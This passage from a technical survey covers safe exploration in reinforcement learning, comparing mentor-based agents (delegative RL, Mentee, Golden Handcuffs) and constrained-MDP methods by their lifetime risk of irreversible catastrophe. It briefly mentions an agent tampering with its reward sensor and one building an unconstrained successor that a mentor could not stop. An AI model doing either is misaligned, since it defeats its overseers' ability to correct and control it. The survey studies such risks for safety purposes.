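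Cosmic rays could, with tiny but positive probability, flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence into the agent's memory, so the probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is less than 1. Cohen still expects the agent to be asymptotically safe, because the share of flipped bits settles in the long run at a low rate that a competent learner can allow for. Cohen calls the danger a risk worth taking, and uses the example to ask what formal results about safety should aim for.

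The example rules out a lifetime risk of exactly zero but does not show that the risk is 1. Some readers took the post to mean that disaster was certain, and Cohen clarified that it meant only a probability above zero. One of them objected that the universe may end before the required flips occur, and that an agent with more experience would probably need more false evidence to change its mind.

The risk from bit flips could be much lower if the agent changes its mind only when $k$ particular bits flip at once. If each bit flips independently with probability $10^{-15}$ per step, the hazard is $10^{-15k}$ per step. If $k$ also rises by one each time the agent's age $t$ grows by a factor of about 30 million, the hazard stays below $1/t^2$ and the lifetime risk is below 1. This does not help against a flip that corrupts the program itself, which extra experience need not protect.

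Asymptotic safety is a weak guarantee when the harm is irreversible. An agent can take a forbidden action only once, so every agent eventually stops taking it, including one that takes it on the first step. A useful guarantee has to limit the risk before then, and several replies proposed bounds that apply at finite times.

One commenter suggested a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, under which the agent is within $\epsilon$ of optimal by time $T$, except with a probability $\delta$ that shrinks as $T$ grows. The commenter thought this was achievable in MDPs but probably not in general environments. Such a bound is stronger than a statement about the limit because it applies by a finite time. But an agent in a trap may still satisfy it, just as it may satisfy asymptotic optimality.

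Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning, her method of handing risky decisions to a mentor, is safe "not just asymptotically". Her 2019 paper bounds the expected loss for every sufficiently high discount factor, and the bound includes losses from traps entered at any point, from the first step onward. It shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, times a constant that depends on the number of hypotheses and other features of the problem. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 10% at $\gamma=0.9999$, a horizon of about 10,000 steps, and reaches 1% only at a horizon of about 100 million steps. The guarantee also assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, though she described an extension that allows a small probability of the mentor doing so.

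A finite-time bound can be informative even when disaster is certain in the long run. Plaut and colleagues note that their rates limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe if the mentor's policy eventually causes a catastrophe. For example, a mentor with a constant one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step has a 90% chance of surviving 100,000 steps. An agent whose chance of surviving that run is at most one percentage point lower than the mentor's has at least an 89% chance.

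The discussion ended with the question of how far such bounds could extend beyond finite MDPs. Kosoy suggested assuming a baseline policy that, catastrophes aside, never strays so far from the best course that recovery would take long. Another participant objected that recovery is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. Her claim seems true of most single actions, but the risk from rare exceptions that the agent cannot recognise would still accumulate over a long run.

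## Agents that ask a mentor before acting

An agent with a mentor can learn to avoid a fatal action without ever trying it. The difficulty is deciding when to ask. An agent that asks at every step is no better than its mentor and takes up all the mentor's time, while one that asks too rarely has to guess which actions are fatal. The main designs differ in their rules for asking and their assumptions about the mentor.

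### Acting only where the mentor might have acted

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any step to the mentor, and then sees what the mentor does and what happens next. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, assumes that the mentor in a finite MDP never takes an action that loses long-run value, and that in every state it takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some fixed $\epsilon$. Her earlier post made the much stronger assumption that the mentor's most likely action was the best one, but did not require the agent to see its own rewards.

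A "sane" mentor in this sense can be quite bad at earning reward. If no action is harmful, a mentor that acts at random is sane, and an agent that always followed its advice would do no better than chance. The agent therefore has to learn from the mentor which actions are safe and work out for itself which of those earn high reward.

It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour in it. The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper then repeats these steps:

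1. At the start of each interval of roughly $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. It plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts. If not, it asks.
3. It updates its beliefs on what it sees, including the mentor's action if it asked.
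4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The check keeps the agent out of traps because a sane mentor never enters one, so any action the mentor sometimes takes must be safe.

Suppose the agent faces the three-action example with unknown labels, and the mentor chooses action 1 or action 2 with equal probability. At first, each label is fatal under two of the six hypotheses, so the agent asks the mentor. If the mentor takes action 2, the reward of 1 identifies it, and the agent repeats it forever. If the mentor takes action 1, the agent still cannot tell which of the other two labels is fatal, so it asks again. The agent never enters the trap, and it needs two answers on average, or a hundred if the mentor takes action 2 only one time in a hundred.

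The general proof relies on each answer being informative. When the agent asks about an action, hypotheses with a total probability of at least $\eta$ imply that the mentor never takes it. The hypothesis that recommended the action also has a probability of at least $\eta$, and implies that the mentor takes it more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Seeing what the mentor does helps to tell these apart. Since a list of $N$ hypotheses leaves only a limited amount to learn, the expected number of questions in an endless run is at most

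$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}\right)},$$

as long as the agent never drops the true hypothesis. With six hypotheses, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, this is about 4,700.

If the agent never dropped hypotheses, it would have to keep asking as long as any hypothesis, however unlikely, implied that the action was unsafe. But it can drop the true hypothesis by mistake, and then nothing protects it from traps. Averaged over the list, the probability of this mistake is at most $(N-1)\eta$, or 5% in the example. Kosoy makes $\eta$ smaller for longer horizons, so the probability goes to zero as the horizon grows.

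The 2019 paper's regret bound has the form

$$C\left[N^6\ln N\left(\frac1\epsilon+A\right)(\tau+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps' worth of reward that a harmless mistake can cost, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Regret here is a share of the total available reward, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With $C=\tau=1$, three actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and six hypotheses, the bound drops below 1 at a horizon of about 2.2 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, it takes about $10^{14}$ steps. The three-action example suggests that the agent can do far better than this in easy cases.

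Michael Cohen objected in a comment that the 2017 result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, because one of Kosoy's proofs assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. But that assumption allows traps, because a trap can be reachable from the starting state.

The 2017 post also covers "corrupt" states, in which the reward signal or the mentor's advice is no longer reliable, for example because the agent has tampered with its reward sensor. The regret bound shrinks at the same rate if the mentor never moves from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one and a good enough action that avoids corruption is always available. *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the same protection covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

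Help can also be a demonstration that lasts many steps. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) lets a learner in a multichain MDP request roll-outs from its current state. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound and the number of roll-outs both depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both grow linearly with the length of the run.

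### Asking in proportion to what the agent expects to learn

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong restriction. Mentee, designed by Cohen and colleagues, gives some weight to every computable environment and also to every policy in a countable class that includes the mentor's. It closely resembles their earlier agent Inq, except that it hands its exploration to the mentor. Let $I_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. At each step, it defers to the mentor with probability

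$$\beta=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}c_m\sum_{k}\min\left(1,\ \eta I_{m,k}/m\right),\qquad c_m=\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},$$

where $k$ runs from 0 to $m-1$, but never back past the start of the run, and $\eta$ is now a constant that sets how readily Mentee explores. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. The mentor's actions teach it about the mentor's policy, and their results teach it about the environment.

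Cohen and colleagues prove that, for agents with a bounded effective horizon, the probability of deferring goes to zero and Mentee's value is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's, both with probability 1. Deferring fades for the same reason that Inq's exploration does: the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Once there is little left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict the results of following the mentor. It can also predict the results of its own plan, so it would change its plan if that plan were worse.

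The theorems do not require the mentor to be good, or even safe, but they do not make Mentee safe either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only its exploration is safe and that it can still destroy itself while pursuing reward. This can happen on the first step. Counting steps from 0, the double sum then has only the $k=0$ terms, so Mentee defers with a probability of at most $\pi^2/6-1$, or about 64%. In the three-action example with unknown labels, it has no reason to prefer any label, and whichever it picks is fatal in a third of the cases. Its average risk on the first step is therefore at least about 12%.

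The second theorem also compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so a trapped Mentee can satisfy it, just as a trapped agent can be asymptotically optimal.

In the experiment, the agents moved around a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Results were similar with several other random seeds.

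The set-up helped Mentee because its mentor never made a fatal mistake and its prior made it very cautious. Under this prior, each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A one in four chance of −30 forever far outweighs a one in four chance of a dispenser, so Mentee had a strong reason to avoid unknown cells even when it was not deferring to the mentor. With a milder penalty or a more optimistic prior, it might have walked into traps while looking for reward.

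### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues rely on distances between situations instead of Bayesian beliefs, which are usually too hard to compute. In their survival model, they assume local generalization, meaning that a mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

The agent keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each one a weight. At every step, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up which action that policy recommends. It then has two reasons to ask:

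- With a small fixed probability, it asks at random and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. This is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning from a set of advisers.
- It also asks if the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that no earlier answer recommending the same action came from a situation within some distance $r$ of the present one. It then does what the mentor says and stores the answer.

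The earlier case must involve the same action the agent is about to take. If the agent is about to brake and the mentor once braked in a nearby state, then braking is nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do now. By local generalization, the chances of survival differ by at most $Lr$. An earlier case in which the mentor swerved would give no evidence about whether braking is safe.

Random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each mistake adds. Multiplying the number of mistakes by the risk per mistake gives the excess risk, the amount by which the agent's chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's. For situations described by one number, with constants and logarithms left out, the agent makes about $T^{1/3}$ mistakes that each add a risk of about $T^{-2/3}$. In a run of 100 million steps, that is about 460 mistakes at 5 in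 a million each, for an excess risk of about 0.2%. The agent asks the mentor on about 4.6% of steps.

If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the excess risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, again leaving out logarithms and constants. Both the excess risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as the horizon $T$ grows.

These results avoid Plaut and colleagues' impossibility theorem by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This condition is demanding. Even the class of rules of the form "act if $x$ is above some cutoff" has an infinite Littlestone dimension, since an adversary can keep choosing situations ever closer to the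 cutoff. These rules have a VC dimension of only 1, and a finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning that for some fixed $\sigma > 0$, no set of situations is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues extend the approach from survival to reward in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. Their proof uses three successive reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

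The first reduction starts from an algorithm that receives the mentor's choice after every step. The new version receives it on only $k$ randomly chosen steps on average, and learns only from those. If the original algorithm makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, the new one makes at most $(T/k)R(k)$ mistakes in $T$ steps. Since one policy in the class agrees with the mentor everywhere, $R(k)$ grows only logarithmically. The more common bound of about $\sqrt k$ would be too weak to give sublinear regret after all the reductions.

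The second adds the familiarity check, which limits the harm each mistake can do, so a bound on mistakes also bounds the risk of catastrophe.

The third is the step from vanishing excess risk to sublinear regret in reward, which requires no change to the algorithm. The proof splits regret into the reward lost because the agent is in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the reward lost because it acts worse than the mentor would in the states it is in. The survival guarantee limits both parts because the agent never uses rewards or payoffs, so the same behaviour satisfies the guarantee for every possible set of payoffs.

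For two actions, the complete algorithm takes the following steps.

1. It sees the current state and draws a proposed action, with probabilities set by the weighted vote of the candidate policies.
2. It finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that action. If this is more than $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ away, it asks, does what the mentor says and stores the answer.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
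4. With probability $k/T$, where $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, it asks the mentor for the right action and updates the weights, even if the state was familiar.

The final theorem states that both regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from a logarithm and factors that depend on $L$, the policy class, the smoothness of the states and how far apart the states are. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. Kosoy and Maillard's group had proved regret bounds with outside help, but only for finitely many states, where an agent with a long enough run can ask about every one.

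The smoothness condition is more restrictive here than it looks, because it allows at most $1/\sigma$ states that an action can lead to with certainty. The reference distribution must give each such state a probability of at least $\sigma$. The condition easily allows a single absorbing state that all crashes lead to. But if a robot can freeze permanently in any of a million positions, $\sigma$ must be one in a million or less, and the regret bound includes a term that grows like $1/\sigma$. Policy classes with finite Littlestone dimension do not need this condition.

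### What the bounds mean in practice

The bounds depend strongly on the number of dimensions. The table shows their values for a run of 100 million steps with $L=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state | Distance that counts as familiar | Mistakes | Excess risk | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
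| 10 | 0.19 | 2.3 | 43% | 43% |

With one dimension, the agent asks on a million steps and its risk of catastrophe is about one percentage point above the mentor's. With ten dimensions, it asks on nearly half of all steps, and its risk may still be 43 points above the mentor's. It makes fewer mistakes, but each one can be far more dangerous, because the agent has to treat a state as familiar even when it is quite far from the states it has asked about. A stricter distance would require far more questions to cover the space. Reducing the excess risk to 1% in ten dimensions would take $10^{44}$ steps.

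Even these figures are optimistic. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18, so for a simple policy class the logarithmic factor alone raises the one-dimensional bound from 1% to almost 20%. The ten-dimensional bound then exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative. Ten numbers is also very few for a real task, since describing the position and speed of each joint in a six-jointed robot arm takes twelve.

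These are worst-case upper bounds, so a real agent might do much better. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" in many dimensions, and do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded mentor decisions could help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

### Expecting the worst from anything new

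*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to Bayesian agents and makes the agent itself wary of the unknown. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the authors extend AIXI's prior over all computable environments to include environments that give a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying anything new. The title refers to employees who are paid too well to risk changing jobs.

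The agent normally maximises expected reward, but it hands control to a mentor in two cases. If the best value it can expect drops to −1 or below, a mentor acts for that step. The agent also starts exploring at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and a randomly chosen mentor then acts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The agent learns about its environment from the results.

The safety theorem concerns any event that a computer program can recognise from the history, such as "the agent has just taken action 0". Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a constant $c$ such that if

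$$L\ge 2^{K+c},$$

the agent's own reward-maximising policy never takes an action that causes the event before a mentor has caused it. This is an absolute guarantee, not a small probability. If no mentor ever takes the forbidden action, the lifetime risk is zero.

The proof resembles the "Try Everything" lemma in reverse. There, the agent could not rule out an environment that pays maximal reward forever after one more try, so it had to try. Here, it cannot rule out an environment that behaves normally until the event first happens and then pays $-L$ forever. Suppose that, just after the event, the agent gives this environment a probability of $q$. Its expected value is then at most

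$$(1-q)\cdot1+q\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)q,$$

which is −1 or lower if $L+1\ge2/q$. If $q$ is one in a million, an $L$ of two million is enough. The agent therefore never takes the action when something better is available, and if nothing is, it hands over to a mentor. The prior guarantees a minimum value of $q$ because a short description of the event allows a short description of this hostile environment.

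The guarantee weakens once a mentor has caused the event. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy still cannot cause the event until it has happened about 36 times, but this protection comes too late if the event is an irreversible action.

The capability theorem limits how often the agent does worse than its best mentor. For any fixed margin, the expected number of the first $T$ steps on which the agent's value falls short by more than that margin grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it leaves out the value lost by having entered a trap, and protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

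The agent also needs a lot of mentoring before it becomes independent. With $\gamma=0.99$, the schedule has a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. Handovers for safety come on top of this. Their expected total is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w,$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. If that environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and $L$ is a million, this is about 70 billion steps. Every extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required $L$, and with it this limit.

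Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the agent's drawbacks. No computer can run it, and it treats good novelty just like bad novelty. A large enough $L$ keeps it from achieving any result that a short program can recognise but that requires more skill than any mentor has. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### When the mentor has a hazard of its own

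All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's survival with the mentor's, so an agent that is likely to die can still meet their standard if its mentor is also likely to die. They say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the safety problem to whoever chooses the mentor.

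Some of a mentor's errors are slips, which happen at random when the mentor acts, and an agent can reduce these by asking less often. Others are errors of judgement, as when a doctor consistently misreads a certain type of scan. An agent that imitates the mentor will copy these however rarely it asks.

Suppose that every step the mentor takes has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip. None of the main theorems allows for this, but the number of questions gives a rough idea of the effect:

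- In the example with six hypotheses, Kosoy's agent asks at most about 4,700 questions on average in an endless run, so slips add less than half a percentage point to its lifetime risk.
- The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks about a million questions in 100 million steps with one-dimensional states. If the mentor's answers contain slips at this rate, the chance of at least one fatal slip is about 63%.
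- The agent with golden handcuffs has a mentor in control for more than 40% of the first 100 million steps (with $\gamma=0.99$), so a fatal slip in that time is practically certain.

Over an endless run, the risk from relying on a mentor depends on the sum of the risks at each step. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the number of mentor steps grows without limit, so any constant hazard per mentor step, however small, makes the lifetime risk 1. The same could happen with Mentee, because its probability of deferring goes to zero but Cohen and colleagues do not prove that these probabilities have a finite sum. Kosoy's agent has a clear advantage because its expected number of questions is finite, although this result requires the environment and the mentor to match one of finitely many hypotheses.

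That advantage comes with a drawback, because Kosoy's agent decides that an action is safe if the mentor would sometimes take it. If every hypothesis allowed for slips, the mentor would sometimes take any action, so the agent would judge every action safe. A version for fallible mentors would have to distinguish actions the mentor rarely takes from actions it takes by mistake.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent learns from several mentors and eventually performs about as well as the most capable one, but it avoids only what every mentor avoids. One reckless mentor is therefore enough to break the safety guarantee, however careful the others are. Adding a mentor can make the agent more capable but also less safe.

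### Mentors who cannot see the danger, or are not there

One alternative to asking a mentor is to have a person watch the agent and block its dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better than Mentee if the person can be trusted to spot danger in time, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they think that in complex environments, people often avoid dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one. A mentor who only has to say what they would do, rather than judge whether an action is safe, can therefore be useful without recognising every danger.

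Asking a mentor helps only if the mentor understands the situation. A mentor who is safe working alone may not be safe taking over something the agent started. If the agent hands over a partly built nuclear reactor to someone who knows nothing about reactors, that person's good sense may not prevent an accident. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern, noting that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. A possible remedy is for the agent to keep a written record of its reasoning for the mentor to read before acting. If the mentor would never start building a reactor without an explanation, an agent that copies the mentor's habits wouldn't either. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a theorem.

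Some dangers arise whatever the agent does, and a mentor may have no safe answer to give. Kosoy wrote in 2017 that her assumptions were still unrealistic for real humans. They include a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe, which makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes. MIRI mentions a later variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that its mentor could not handle alone.

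Mentors also have limited time. An agent that acts ten times a second completes 100 million steps in about four months. If it asks on 1% of them, it needs an answer every ten seconds on average, day and night. In the models, the answer arrives before the agent has to act, which for this agent means within a tenth of a second. A surgical robot can perhaps hold still while it waits, though a car on a motorway cannot. The agent needs the most help early on, when nearly everything is unfamiliar.

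Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent with no mentor available could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. This works only when there is some warning before the fatal harm, and their current model does not include these milder experiences.

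## Safety constraints on exploration and what they mean over a long run

A designer can restrict in advance which actions the agent may try, so that it does not have to keep asking a mentor. The restriction can be a limit on cost, a limit on probability, or a requirement that the agent can always return to a safe state. Each type requires different prior knowledge, and two limits with the same numerical value can allow very different lifetime risks.

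### One limit for the run or one for each episode

If a designer accepts a 0.1% risk per episode and the agent runs that full risk every time, the probability that it has taken the forbidden action is 9.5% after 100 episodes, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. If the 0.1% limit applies to the whole run instead, the probability never exceeds 0.1%.

Other wordings differ just as much. In the table, $D_t$ is 1 if the agent takes the forbidden action at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the hazard.

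| What the designer limits to 0.1% | Formula | Highest lifetime risk allowed |
|---|---|---:|
| Hazard at each step | $p_t\le 0.001$ | 100% |
| Long-run average count per step | $\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t<T} D_t\le 0.001$ | 100% |
| Expected discounted count | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t D_t\le 0.001$ | 100% |
| Expected total count | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t D_t\le 0.001$ | 0.1% |
| Probability of ever taking the action | $P\left(\sum_t D_t\ge 1\right)\le 0.001$ | 0.1% |

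A constraint on how often an agent takes an irreversible action, averaged over an endless run, does not restrict what the agent does. The action can happen only once, so its average count per step is zero whatever the agent does.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost signal alongside the reward. The agent maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, usually with a discount:

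$$\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right)\le C .$$

The designer has to be able to recognise costly events but doesn't need to know in advance which actions cause them. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a cost limit of 0.1 on the expected count of a fatal but rewarding action makes 0.1 the uniquely optimal probability of taking it, which no penalty could do.

If the forbidden action has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability that the agent ever takes the forbidden action. With discounting, the expected cost can be far lower than that probability. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost limit of $C=0.001$, the constraint allows a constant hazard of about 1 in 100,000 per step, which makes the action certain eventually. It also allows the agent to plan to take the action with certainty at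 step 688, because the discounted cost is then just under 0.001.

When a harm can happen repeatedly, a limit on its average also does not determine how the harm is spread across runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the expected damage may be at most $c$, the best policy that ignores the past goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step. With $c=5$, one run in six has no damage, a third have more than five units, and 2.6% have at least twenty.

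The agent can also violate the limit during training. Castellano and colleagues note that the usual methods meet it only in the long run, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. The lifetime risk includes everything the agent does while it learns, so even a perfectly safe final policy does not help if the agent took the forbidden action early in training.

### Limits on the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state

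Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023), in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, limit the lifetime risk itself. For a set $F$ of forbidden states, they require that

$$P^{\pi}\left(s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\mid s_0=s\right)\le\theta$$

from every starting state $s$, and they look for a policy without randomness that earns as much as possible within this limit. The designer has to label the forbidden states, and the agent has to know or learn how likely each action is to lead to them.

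Under this limit, whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose $\theta$ is 10%, and a shortcut available every day is fatal 6% of the time. If the agent's policy is to avoid the shortcut, using it once adds only 6% to the lifetime risk, so it looks acceptable. Once the policy is to use it every day, the lifetime risk is 100% and the shortcut looks unacceptable. The agent goes back to avoiding it, which makes it look acceptable again. A simple learning method can switch between the two policies forever.

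Lee and colleagues give a counterexample of this type. One remedy, from their earlier work, is to keep every previous constraint in force, so that an action that fails the test once stays excluded. But risk estimates are often little better than random early in training, and this remedy would make their errors permanent. In their 2023 paper, they prove that another method is stable, but it is overcautious and meets only some of their requirements. They recommend a less cautious version, which is a heuristic.

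An agent that makes a new plan every day can exceed a limit on its lifetime risk of death even if each plan satisfies that limit. With a limit of 10%, for example, it can plan each morning to use the shortcut that day and never again, at a risk of 6%. If it survives, it makes the same plan the next morning, and after twelve days it is more likely to be dead than alive. To stay within the limit, it has to subtract the risk it has already taken from the 10% each time it plans, as with the risk budgets for endless runs.

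### Constraints that must hold with probability one

Castellano and colleagues require that total damage never exceed a budget $\Delta$:

$$P\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}D_{t+1}\le\Delta\right)=1 .$$

Here $D$ counts units of damage. For a forbidden action, the damage budget $\Delta$ is 0, and so is the lifetime risk. With a larger budget, the agent has to remember how much it has used. In the left-right example, the best policy goes left exactly $\Delta$ times and then right, which no policy that ignores the past can do.

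To find out which actions are allowed, the agent works out the smallest budget $k^*(s,a)$ with which it can safely take action $a$ in state $s$:

$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\left[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum assumes the worst possible outcome, and the minimum assumes that the agent then acts as carefully as it can. In the three-action example, if entering the trap counts as one unit of damage, $k^*$ is 1 for action 0 and 0 for actions 1 and 2. An agent with no budget may therefore take either of the harmless actions but never action 0.

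The formula needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, an agent can find them all with confidence $1-\delta$ by trying each action in each state

$$N\ge\frac1\mu\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

times, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions and 99% confidence, this is about 1,600 tries for $\mu=0.01$ and 16 million for $\mu$ of one in a million. The tries include the damaging actions, so they have to take place in a simulator. A constraint that should hold with probability one then holds only with 99% confidence, and only if no outcome is rarer than $\mu$.

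Requiring certainty also makes the constraint impossible to satisfy if a hardware fault can cause the forbidden action whatever the agent does. A policy with a lifetime risk of one in a trillion then fails just as one with a risk of one half does.

### Staying where there is a way back

A designer who cannot list the forbidden actions can require the agent to avoid states it cannot return from. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) restricts the agent to policies that always let it return to any state it has visited. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues describe this approach as costly.

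Later methods start from a small set of states known to be safe and enlarge it. They add a state only if the agent can get there safely and get back. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend this to environments where the result of an action is partly random, such as a rover that may skid. Let $S$ be the set already known to be safe and $I$ a larger set that also seems safe. The agent may add a state $x$ only if it has some way of acting for which

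$$P\left(X_t\in S\text{ for some }t\mid X_0=x\right)=1,$$

and which never takes it outside $I$. The algorithm removes from $I$ every state that fails this test, then tests the rest again, because the agent may have needed a removed state to get back.

The agent is certain to return eventually, for the same reason that a constant hazard makes a forbidden action certain. In a finite set of states, there is some number of steps within which the agent always has at least a minimum chance of getting back. If it fails, it is still inside the set and has at least that chance again. With a 5% chance in every ten steps, the probability that it gets back within 1,000 steps is 99.4%.

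This method requires a safe starting set that the agent can always choose to stay in, the exact probability of every transition, and a limit on how sharply safety varies between states. If all three are correct, random transitions add nothing to the lifetime risk, which is then the probability that the agent has misjudged which states are safe.

For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent have a way back, so they can no longer guarantee that it can finish its task. They describe the agent as still safe at each moment. But they model the noise as Gaussian, so every move has some chance of ending arbitrarily far from its target. The agent can therefore make a violation unlikely on each step but not impossible, and these small chances add up over a long run.

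Requiring a way back also rules out irreversible actions that would do good. For example, an agent could not enter a room where nothing can go wrong if it could never leave.

### A bound that holds for all times at once

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove a limit on lifetime risk that holds both during and after learning. Their agent moves over a finite grid, like a rover on Mars. Each cell $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, and the agent must stay in cells where $g(s) \ge h$. When the agent visits a cell, it gets noisy measurements of the cell's safety and reward. The proof has four steps.

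1. The agent estimates $g(s)$ by averaging the measurements it has taken within a distance $\lambda$ of $s$. In the simplest version, with $n$ such measurements, it puts an interval around the estimate that extends by

$$\beta=L\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+n}}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{2|\mathcal S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+n}\right)}$$

 in each direction. Here $L$ is the most that $g$ can change per unit of distance, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The first term allows for differences between nearby cells and the second for noise.

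2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these intervals contain the true values, in every cell and at every time.

3. The agent certifies a new cell $s$ only if a cell $s'$ that it has already certified is safe enough and close enough. If $l(s')$ is the lower end of the interval for $s'$, the condition is $l(s')-L\lVert s-s'\rVert\ge h$. As long as the intervals are correct,

$$g(s)\ge g(s')-L\lVert s-s'\rVert\ge l(s')-L\lVert s-s'\rVert\ge h .$$

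 The starting cells are safe, so by induction every certified cell is safe.

4. The agent moves only between certified cells. It knows exactly where each action leads, so it never leaves them.

The agent can enter an unsafe cell only if some interval is wrong, and step 2 limits the probability that any interval is ever wrong to $\delta$. The lifetime risk is therefore at most $\delta$, however long the run.

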